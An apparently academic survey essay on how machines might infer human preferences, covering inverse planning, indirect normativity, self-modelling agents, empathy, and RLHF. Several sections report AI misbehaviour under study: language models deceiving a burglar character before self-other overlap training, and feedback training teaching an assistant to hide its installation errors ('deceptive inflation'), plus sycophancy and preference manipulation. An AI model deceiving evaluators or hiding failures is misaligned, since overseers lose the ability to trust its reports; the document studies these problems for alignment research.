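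Asking the emulation which of its choices it regrets would help a great deal in practice, but its answer is one more piece of behaviour, so it was already in the table. If the real Omar says that he regrets the doughnut, the Omar who hates salad would say so too, because he does everything the real Omar does. To believe the answer, you have to assume that people report their wants fairly truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

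Unlike a table of behaviour, an emulation lets us see how it works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These reward functions are exact opposites, but her call fits both.

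If Alice were a program, you could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. You would first have to be sure that the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains have no named variables, so somebody reading Omar's emulation would have to decide which activity in it counts as wanting a doughnut and which as merely expecting one. A good theory of the brain might settle this, but having the copy doesn't give you that theory.

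### Letting the copy think it over

It is also possible to use an emulation without sorting its choices into wants and mistakes. Christiano (2012) proposed a way to do this in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a goal by describing a process that would work the goal out. In Christiano's version, the process is a person thinking. You take a mathematical model of someone's brain and place it in a simulated environment where it can reflect for a very long time with powerful resources. The machine's goal is then whatever the person finally decides on. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a definition of U(*w*), the value of a possible world *w*:

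U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after ideal reflection.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares it to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". The definition is precise, though nobody can work the number out exactly. The machine might not need to run the emulation, because it could act on its best estimate of the verdict. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

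If a copy of Omar spent a week in a quiet room thinking about lunch, he would very likely decide in favour of salad, and nobody would need a theory of temptation to find this out. But the result depends on the room. If there were a tray of fresh doughnuts on the desk, he might conclude that he had been too strict with himself. Designers who leave out the doughnuts give priority to Omar's plan at eight over his choice at the shop door. Evans and colleagues did the same openly when they defined his preference by the undiscounted values.

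The blog post illustrates this objection with hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but knowing what it is like to be hungry may be part of why people care about suffering, so there is also a reason to include it. Somebody also has to choose whose brain to copy and how long to let it think, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about whether 300 years of reflection are better than 200. These choices would matter less if almost everybody eventually reached the same conclusions. That is possible, but relying on it is risky because a powerful machine pursuing a slightly wrong goal may produce a very bad world.

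Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why it is hard to check whether reflection has gone well. Suppose a robot has the goal "maximise paperclips" written in its code. You can make it cleverer, then check the code to see whether the goal has survived. People have no such line of code, so there is no independent way to tell whether reflection has clarified someone's values or replaced them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may see its effect as brainwashing before reading it, but will see it as insight afterwards. It isn't clear whether ideal reflection should include reading this book.

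Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines bouncing light around. This version can't explain to the present Carlsmith why that world is better than one of happy puppies. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has automatic authority over what you should value, so you have to decide how much authority to give each one.

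Indirect normativity avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it stipulates that the result of a certain process counts as what the person wants. This is reasonable for small amounts of reflection, since most people would accept the decision they would make after a good night's sleep with the facts in front of them. It is much harder to accept the conclusions of someone who has spent centuries in a simulation.

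### Are preferences facts or interpretations?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and they largely agree. It is disputed whether any fact makes the assumptions correct.

Armstrong thinks there isn't. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that to say someone has certain preferences is to interpret them in a certain way. He builds on Dennett's "intentional stance", in which you treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps you predict it, as it does with a program that plays Go. Armstrong's "preference stance" allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to find out what would satisfy the agent. He points out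 that a stance can be excellent for prediction and useless for this purpose. Every pair in the table predicts Omar perfectly, for example, but they disagree about whether to bring him a salad. People take much the same stance towards one another by instinct, so its results feel like plain facts. (Armstrong thinks a machine would need something like human empathy to arrive at the same results.)

He was replying to a commenter called Veedrac, who had objected that the theorem is about mathematical functions. Veedrac argued that it doesn't show that simplicity fails to distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably gets the opposite.

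A forum commenter on *a test for those who propose to “extract” or “extrapolate” our preferences* sides with Armstrong, arguing that a physical description of the world doesn't contain any preferences. A list of particles and their positions doesn't include temperature either, and a critic in the discussion of Armstrong's post uses temperature to argue that preferences are real. You can represent temperature by numbers that go up as things get hotter or by numbers that go down, and neither is much simpler. Anders Celsius's original scale had water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, but boiling water was still hotter than ice. Similarly, being able to model a person's preferences mathematically in many ways doesn't prove that the person has none.

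This is a good reply to the claim that preferences can't be facts, but it doesn't tell a machine how to find them. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones whatever scale we use, and that shows which end of the scale is hot. The critic thinks feelings do the same for preferences. There is a fact about what agony is like, and anyone who believed that people love agony and keep avoiding it by mistake would be factually wrong. Armstrong denies that an outside observer must describe people as having any specific preferences, but he thinks it is enough that people have them in a subjective sense.

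If the critic is right, a machine that understood feelings could rule out the possibility that Omar hates everything he eats. But it would still have to decide whether his plan or his lapse shows what he wants, because he does enjoy doughnuts.

### How far a few labelled examples go

On either view, the machine needs information that behaviour alone doesn't provide, and people could supply some of it by labelling examples. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will let a machine infer the rest. They call an early version of Shah and colleagues' work a promising first try.

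Two labels are enough to reject all the silly pairs in the table. Suppose someone tells the machine that Omar was sensible to drink the tea beside his desk, and that he made a mistake when he bought the doughnut. If Omar wants nothing, or wants whatever he does, he can't make mistakes. If he wants anything except what he does, or if all his wants are reversed, drinking the tea was a mistake too.

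But the machine can keep a silly pair by adding an exception. "Omar wants whatever he does, except at the doughnut shop" fits both labels. It is also far shorter than a full account of his biases, if Armstrong and Mindermann are right about how long that account would be. More labels force the machine to add more exceptions, until a general rule about temptation becomes shorter than the list. A few labels can therefore show whether the machine has Omar's preferences backwards, but probably not what they are in detail. Nobody knows how many labels a real person would require. Shah and colleagues used thousands, and only for simulated people.

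The labels also depend on who provides them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more general assumption that might replace many of the labels. A machine could assume "resource rationality" instead of preferring simple explanations. Resource rationality means that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. For example, acting out of habit saves the effort of planning. This assumption excludes planners that aim for the worst. It also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, which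 would presumably favour Omar's plan.

Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, that biases were a good use of limited computation in the conditions in which humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and that it wrongly treats what evolution selected for as people's goals. Resource rationality also explains some mistakes better than others. It explains why a man who stops planning early misses a better route, but it is less helpful for explaining why Omar buys the doughnut, since he can easily work out that he could have salad instead.

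### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. They call the usual approach "preferentist". On this approach, people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, being rational means doing this as well as possible, and a machine should satisfy its user's preferences, or some aggregate if it serves many people. The approach is common. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

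One objection is that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health. They judge the options by each relevant value, then weigh those judgments against one another to reach a decision. A machine that has only the ranking will have trouble predicting what the person would endorse in a new situation.

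Sometimes people can't weigh their options against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. A reward function has to score one of them higher or both the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this restriction does little harm in narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

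Preferences also change, sometimes because a machine changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the goal is only to satisfy the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's preferences from one that shapes them. Armstrong and Mindermann had already described a mild case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the product. The purchases are equally consistent with a rational person who has a new desire and a person whose old desires the advertisement has overridden.

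Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. The norms for a general assistant would describe a good assistant, one that admits it is unsure what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on human ratings. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it.

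*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, also rejects preferentism but questions the negotiation, because people with harmful values may agree on harmful norms. The paper proposes a minimum standard that no agreement can override, with room for disagreement above it, and acknowledges that this would rule out many preferences people actually have. Someone still has to set the standard, and people will disagree about that too.

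A defender of preferences could also reply that a good assistant still has to find out what Omar values, and his values are as hidden as his rewards. Dividing his decision into evaluating, weighing and deciding adds hidden steps, and so adds ways to explain why he chose the doughnut. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values, and that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their proposal is more useful for deciding what a machine should do while it remains uncertain than for discovering what Omar values. People can write down what they expect of an assistant and argue about it, which is much easier than agreeing on Omar's reward function. They might agree, for instance, that when he reaches the shop door it should remind him of the salad and then let him choose.

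## Can a machine use its own decision process as a model of a person?

Every method of inferring preferences described so far needs a choice model, and designers have trouble writing a good one. Simulation by reuse avoids this by using the machine's own decision process as the model. It works well between machines that share a design, but researchers know much less about how well it would work for modelling people. Some also hope that a machine that modelled people this way would come to care about them.

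### Guessing a goal from a move

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play simple games on a grid. In one game there are twelve coins in three colours, and each agent has a target colour that its partner can't see. Suppose the targets are orange and cyan. If the two agents together collect *o* orange, *c* cyan and *r* red coins, each gets *o*² + *c*² − *r*². An agent therefore does better if it infers its partner's colour and picks up those coins too.

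Each agent chooses its moves with a neural network. The network's inputs are the grid as seen from the agent's own position, the agent's goal, and its guess about its partner's goal. To interpret the partner, the agent runs the same network with the inputs swapped:

1. It starts the game with a guess that gives every colour equal weight.
2. It watches the partner move.
3. It runs its own network from the partner's position, as if the guessed goal were its own, and gets a probability for each possible move.
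4. It adjusts the guess so that the move it saw becomes more probable, usually repeating this ten times.
5. It uses the new guess to choose its own next move.

For example, suppose the partner stands between an orange coin on its left and a cyan coin on its right. The agent's own network would go left with probability 0.8 if its goal were the orange coin and 0.1 if its goal were the cyan one. The partner goes left, so the agent's guess about the partner's goal shifts towards orange. This is inverse planning with the agent's own policy as the choice model. The network changes only after a game, through ordinary reinforcement learning.

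Raileanu and colleagues compared these agents with one that had no model of its partner and two that learned to predict the partner's next move without representing its goal. In the coin game, the agents that reused their own policy scored higher than all three, though lower than an agent that knew its partner's colour from the start. The two predictors got the partner's next move right about half the time but did not learn its goal from this: they picked up no more coins of the partner's colour than of the colour that lost them points.

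A second game was competitive, with enough ingredients for only one agent to complete its recipe. The agents that reused their policy won about 75 to 80 percent of these games against the same three rivals. Across all the games, they guessed the right goal roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. In the coin and recipe games, most correct guesses came within the first five steps.

### Why the agents have to be alike

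These agents had learned the same games by the same method and chose from the same short list of possible goals, so each agent's own policy was an almost exact model of its partner's choices, including the mistakes. If both agents tend to overlook coins in the corners, for example, neither will conclude that the other dislikes them. This meets both of Goldman's conditions for a good simulation, because the agent starts from the right state and runs the right kind of process.

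In the third game, the agents can have different experience, because one has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through. An agent can interpret a partner heading for a switch only if it has learned to work the switches itself. The agents did learn both roles, but this took time, and their lead over the other methods was smaller than in the first two games.

Reuse also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that any reward function can explain any behaviour if you pair it with a suitable planner. An agent that reuses its own policy doesn't search for a planner, because it assumes that everyone else chooses as it does. A machine that chooses what it prefers would never conclude that Omar hates both doughnuts and salad and always picks the one he hates more. But reuse still relies on an assumption about how Omar chooses. A machine that gives no extra weight to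 immediate rewards would mistake his lapses for a preference for doughnuts, and an engineer could correct this only by giving the machine itself a bias towards immediate rewards.

One way to relax the assumption is to treat the machine's own process as a first guess. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) start with a copy of an agent's networks and train it to fit what the agent observes, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Their agent had learned to collect food on a small grid. It then watched a recording of another agent heading for one edge, next to a randomly moving decoy. After about 35 rounds of training, the adjusted copy could reach the edge almost as well as the observed agent, so it must have learned to disregard the decoy. But the two agents had the same architecture, and Kuhn and colleagues have not tested how quickly the method gets worse as the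 agents become less alike.

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes a modest test of this kind. An observer that had learned from its own behaviour watched actors that planned with more or less computation than it did, or moved at a different speed. Representing the actors' beliefs explicitly still helped it predict their goals, though less consistently. The differences between a machine and a person are far larger and include having a body and a childhood.

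### Training a model to treat others as itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to make a language model's internal activity more similar when it processes information about itself and about others. They hoped this would make the model less likely to deceive. The idea came from neuroscience. In people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, brain responses to their own and other people's distress overlap more than usual, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap.

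They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob plans to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activity A at one layer of the network, and adjusted the model to reduce

loss = average of (A_self − A_other)².

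To test the result, the researchers told the model that it was in a house with Bob, a burglar. One room held a cheap object and another held an expensive one, and the model was told that both it and Bob wanted to steal the expensive one. When Bob asked where that object was, the researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the cheap one. The table shows how often three models did this, along with their scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general ability.

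| Model | Deceptive answers before (%) | When asked to be honest (%) | After training (%) | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 8.96, 8.50 |

Deception fell sharply with a small loss of ability, while asking the models to be honest had no effect. The two larger models also became less deceptive in new stories. In a treasure hunt, they went from deceiving Bob almost every time to never deceiving him, but Mistral still deceived him in 99.7 percent of cases. Gemma became honest even though its overlap increased only in the attention layers, where the training was applied, and not in the other main type of layer, which raises a question about the mechanism.

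Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. Other critics worry, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did about inverse reinforcement learning, that a machine may confuse its user's wants with its own. For example, a machine that prefers tea might bring Omar tea when he asked for coffee.

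Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the models could still tell their own beliefs from Bob's. In another story, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys did so 95 percent of the time.

But this check didn't cover wants that differ from the model's own. In the burglar story, Bob is looking for the expensive object, which the model would also choose, so the honest answer is the room it would recommend to itself. A model that had become egocentric, and gave everyone the advice it would give itself, would get a perfect score. Repeating the test with a Bob who is looking for the cheap object would help, because an honest model would send him to that object and an egocentric one would send him to the expensive one.

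This matters because Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending the method to a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's. Working out what somebody else wants requires keeping the two distinct, and they say the extension would need careful balancing to avoid harming tasks that depend on that distinction.

### Knowing what someone wants and caring about it

Modelling what someone wants and caring about it are separate abilities. A con artist, for example, needs an excellent model of what the victim wants. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which the two can be varied independently. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets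 0.

Each agent represents its partner with a model of the same form as its own but with different settings, which it can learn from the partner's moves. It then gives each of its own possible moves the value

(1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points.

The number λ measures how much the agent cares about its partner. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. If λ is 0, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 4*q* + 1, which is always more. The agent would still defect even if it learned to predict its partner perfectly. In a single round, cooperating is better only when λ is greater than (1 + *q*)/5, which is 0.4 for a partner that is sure to cooperate.

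In simulations of the repeated game, too, learning more about the partner didn't make agents with λ = 0 cooperate. Agents cooperated steadily when both cared enough, but when only one did, the other exploited it.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, more directly combined reusing an agent's own model with caring about others. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies the same predictor to what it sees happen to the others. A separate term in its objective makes it care about the rewards it predicts for them, for example by penalising inequality. In one game, agents have to clean a river, which earns them nothing, so that apples will keep growing for everyone. With the inequality term, agents that estimated each other's rewards produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and their worst-off agent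 got more than twice as much. In another game, where agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow, agents that could see the true rewards harvested more.

In the main experiments, the same events rewarded every agent, so each agent's predictor also worked for the others. Mohamed and colleagues point out that when rewards differ, the agent estimates the reward it would have received in the other's place. Such a machine, if it enjoyed wool, would see Nadia in wool gloves and conclude that she was happy, so it would give her the wrong present even though it cared about her. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) explicitly assumes that the machine and the person have the same reward function, and leaves the harder case of different reward functions to future work.

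### Would caring come almost for free?

In these experiments, the designers built in the caring. Kaj Sotala argues in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) that a machine able to simulate people would need very little more to care about them. People simulate one another all the time. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has a rough idea of what the other would prefer. Sotala suggests that love and kindness add one component to this simulation, which makes it rewarding to imagine the other person getting what they want. He has no interest in dolls, but he is pleased when a friend who collects them gets a new one, because he can imagine her pleasure.

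If he is right, making machines better at following instructions also gives them much of what they need to be kind, since both require simulating what people want. His account also avoids the egocentric error in the wool example, because he values his friend getting what *she* wants, so he would want to know if she lost interest in dolls.

The hypothesis is plausible as a claim about how little machinery caring requires. In Albarracin and colleagues' agents, it takes a single number, the weight on a partner's outcomes. But the researchers had to choose that number themselves, and they note that a negative weight would produce spite from the same simulation. So caring may have to be added deliberately, even if the addition is very small. One reader of Sotala's post warned that kindness may feel simple to us only because the brain does the complicated part unconsciously. Sotala himself worries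 that a machine might fix on the preferences of one person or a small group and ignore everyone else's.

Beren Millidge, in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), explains why empathy might arise without anyone building it in. A brain receives rewards in only a few of the situations it could meet, so it has to learn a reward model (here, one that predicts its own rewards) to estimate how good the rest would be. It also has to represent the world compactly. Storing "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" separately would take twice the space and learning, so the brain stores them close together. A reward model that has learned that one's own pain is bad will then treat somebody else's pain as somewhat bad too. Millidge calls this a kind of misgeneralisation. It would explain why people feel more for those who resemble them, and why rats will refuse to pull a lever for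 food if doing so shocks another rat.

Millidge thinks a machine's empathy depends on how close its representations of people are to its representations of itself. He doesn't think understanding others is enough to produce empathy. He expects any powerful learner to model other minds because this helps it predict them, but he accepts that a machine could do so perfectly and feel nothing.

Evidence is mixed on how much a language model's own decision process overlaps with its model of a person. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt various emotions, and found a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. These patterns also affected the model's own choices. When the researchers added the "blissful" pattern while the model considered certain activities, it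 chose those activities more often, and adding the "hostile" pattern made it choose them less often. The model therefore uses some of the same representations for characters' emotions and for its own decisions. But according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the same study found that the model also distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other person's.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) identified a pattern of activity in 25 language models that distinguishes sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and other things. The pattern was stronger than average when a user insulted or gaslit the model, and weaker than average when the user described their own suffering. The patterns for fear and negative emotion were strongest when the user was the one suffering. The researchers measured activity just before the model replied, so the pain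 pattern may represent the pain of whoever is about to speak rather than the model's in particular. Either way, Millidge can't assume that a model represents a user's pain much as it represents harm to itself. Nobody knows, either, whether these patterns do what the reward model does in his argument.

### Would learning correct it?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, replied to Millidge in *Against empathy-by-default* that a reward model will learn to tell your own experiences from other people's, because its purpose is to predict your rewards. Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. A child who loves tofu might be pleased to see feta for the first time, but only until tasting it. Similarly, your eating tofu has something in common with a friend's eating it, but only your own meal fills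 you up.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 when it charges its battery. When it sees another robot charging, it at first expects a reward of 4 but receives nothing. If the expectation halves each time this happens, it falls to 2 after the first occasion and about 0.1 after the fifth. Byrnes thinks any empathy of this sort would disappear in early childhood, yet adults will endure torture for the sake of others.

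He accepts that the two ideas remain linked, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu still uses whatever the brain knows about tofu. He also accepts that people simulate one another by default, but denies that they must therefore share each other's feelings. A reader of his post gave the example of coming from behind to win a strategy game, when he imagines his opponent's dismay quite accurately and is delighted by it.

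Another reader suggested that other people's happiness often does predict a child's own rewards, because happy parents look after their children better, so learning might strengthen the link. Byrnes answered that children also learn that they mustn't drive, but stop following that rule as soon as they are old enough. If concern for others rested on self-interest, it should likewise end when children can support themselves.

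Byrnes is right that a learner will correct the spillover if it keeps updating its reward model from its own rewards. But developers could stop updating the reward model after training, and then any spillover would remain. Mohamed and colleagues avoid the correction in another way. Their agents learn the predictor only from their own experience and apply it from the other agent's point of view, so another agent's apple keeps its full value. The agents' objective then includes that value as something to pursue. Byrnes says that a special mechanism could protect the spillover, but he wants anyone who relies on one to explain how it works, and Mohamed and colleagues can easily point to theirs because they wrote it.

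### Is human kindness an accident?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose view Sotala was arguing against, thinks that kindness like ours depends on details of human evolution that a machine wouldn't share. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, or a mind that others could easily read, might have done the same. People may also feel each other's pain partly because the brain models other people with the machinery it uses to model itself. A machine with a different architecture might represent humans in a format that has little to do with its own equivalent of pain.

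A kind person must also decide how far to adopt another person's goals, how long to stay patient, and how to guard against cheats. Soares expects a very different mind to make these decisions so differently that we wouldn't call the result kind. Sotala replies that evolution shaped the rules for when people feel kindness and when they feel envy or fear, but that the motive underlying kindness is simple. He adds that a machine needn't have competing motives such as envy and fear.

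Soares's argument is strongest against the hope that kindness will appear by itself. It is weaker against writing concern for others into the objective, as Albarracin, Mohamed and their colleagues did, because that doesn't require the machine to repeat our evolution. Designers still have to choose the settings, though, and even in the prisoner's dilemma the same amount of concern led to steady cooperation with one partner and exploitation by another.

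Soares has a further objection, which also applies to built-in kindness. A machine able to examine its own motives might notice that it is kind to people it can see and indifferent to those it can't, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the kindness. People sometimes resolve such conflicts by becoming kinder. For example, someone who enjoys sneering at opponents may feel a slight doubt about it and eventually stop. Soares takes this as evidence that a small difference in how a mind reflects can change what it ends up valuing. None of the agents in these experiments could reflect on their motives in this way, so the experiments can't show whether their concern for others would survive it.

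## What do systems trained on human feedback learn about the people who give it?

The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a simpler method than any in those experiments. People judge the chatbot's answers, and the developers train it to give answers that people would judge well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A system trained this way learns what its evaluators approve of, which depends on what they want, but also on what they saw and what they believed about it.

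### From comparisons to a policy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a tax form. The chatbot writes two answers, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score for the answer. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann rationality formula for two options, with the scores as rewards and β set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters choose answer A over answer B eight times in ten, A should score about 1.39 higher, the same gap as between Omar's coffee and tea.

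The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result, in which the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is the old probability multiplied by exp(*k* × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here *k* measures how hard the developers train.

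The Bradley-Terry formula is a small theory of how people choose. It assumes that each answer has a single value, the same for everyone, and that raters misjudge which answer is better only through random errors, which become rarer as the gap in value grows. The network that produces the scores has no such theory built in. It simulates the raters by imitating their verdicts, so anything that reliably sways them toward an answer raises its score. The formula then treats the predicted verdicts as evidence of what is good. If raters trust a confident tone too readily, confident answers will score well, just as a system that assumes Omar is unbiased will infer that he prefers doughnuts.

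### When raters want different things

Suppose answer A explains the tax form in technical terms and answer B explains it in plain ones. Of a hundred raters, sixty know the terms and prefer A by 1, because it is shorter. The other forty can't follow A and prefer B by 5. If they all pick the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, and the reward model scores it ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher. But A's average advantage is

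(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4,

so B is better by 1.4 on average. Training then exaggerates the majority's lead. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time, it will give A 88 percent of the time when *k* is 5 and 98 percent when *k* is 10.

Asking more raters wouldn't help. If the forty preferred B by only 0.1, they would vote the same way, but A would then be better on average, by 0.56. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as whether a rater knows tax vocabulary. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not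 read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so feedback teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

The result also depends on how carefully people choose. If the tax raters made random slips at the rate the formula assumes, the sixty would pick A only 73 percent of the time, because they don't much mind which answer they get. The forty would almost never slip, so B would win by 56 to 44. Mistakes help show how much people care, as they did with Omar, but the reward model would still put B ahead by only 0.24 instead of 1.4.

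With more than two answers, the fitted scores can depart from majority opinion too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here uses the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. A third answer, C, might be a rambling explanation in plain language. Everybody thinks C is worse than B, but the forty still prefer it to A.

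| Answer | Wins against A (%) | Wins against B (%) | Wins against C (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B now comes first, although most raters prefer A to B. That happens to be the better outcome here, but B would also come first if the forty raters who prefer it to A barely cared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the faults that feedback training inherits from Borda voting, in which an option can beat every rival head to head and still lose. Raters can also gain by lying. If the sixty who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first again.

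Disagreement doesn't always cause these problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches average benefit if people's opinions vary in the same way around every answer, as they might with ordinary differences in taste. The danger is greatest when an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model had no information about which criterion each rater had used. They then checked how it scored answers to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

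| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer (%) | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Range, using the average | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Range, using the lowest 1 percent | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The range helped only when the researchers used its lower end, so that an answer some raters would strongly reject got a low score. This is a sensible precaution against harmful answers, but the researchers' theorem still applies because the range also comes from comparisons. Developers can use the range to see that people disagree about the tax answers, but not to tell reliably how badly the forty need the plain one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong feelings is also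 risky, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

### Judging what you can't see

Even a single evaluator with settled preferences can mislead a reward model if she sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

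Suppose that, for a person rating an assistant's work, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because she won't know that anything needs fixing. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a log with no visible error hides a failure, she values it at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. She prefers this to −4, so her feedback trains the assistant to hide its errors. Hiding them would look worse to her than admitting them only if she put the chance above two-thirds.

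Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The assistant needn't intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever looks good. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the opposite problem can arise, "overjustification", in which the assistant accepts a worse result in order to prove that it has done well. It may, for example, print long logs of successful installations that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They proved that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and standard training favours a worse policy over the best one, then that worse policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

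A learner that knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log could do better by looking for values that would produce her verdicts given those beliefs, instead of assuming that she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation task. Standard training failed in all four, while the learner that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not settle which policy was best.

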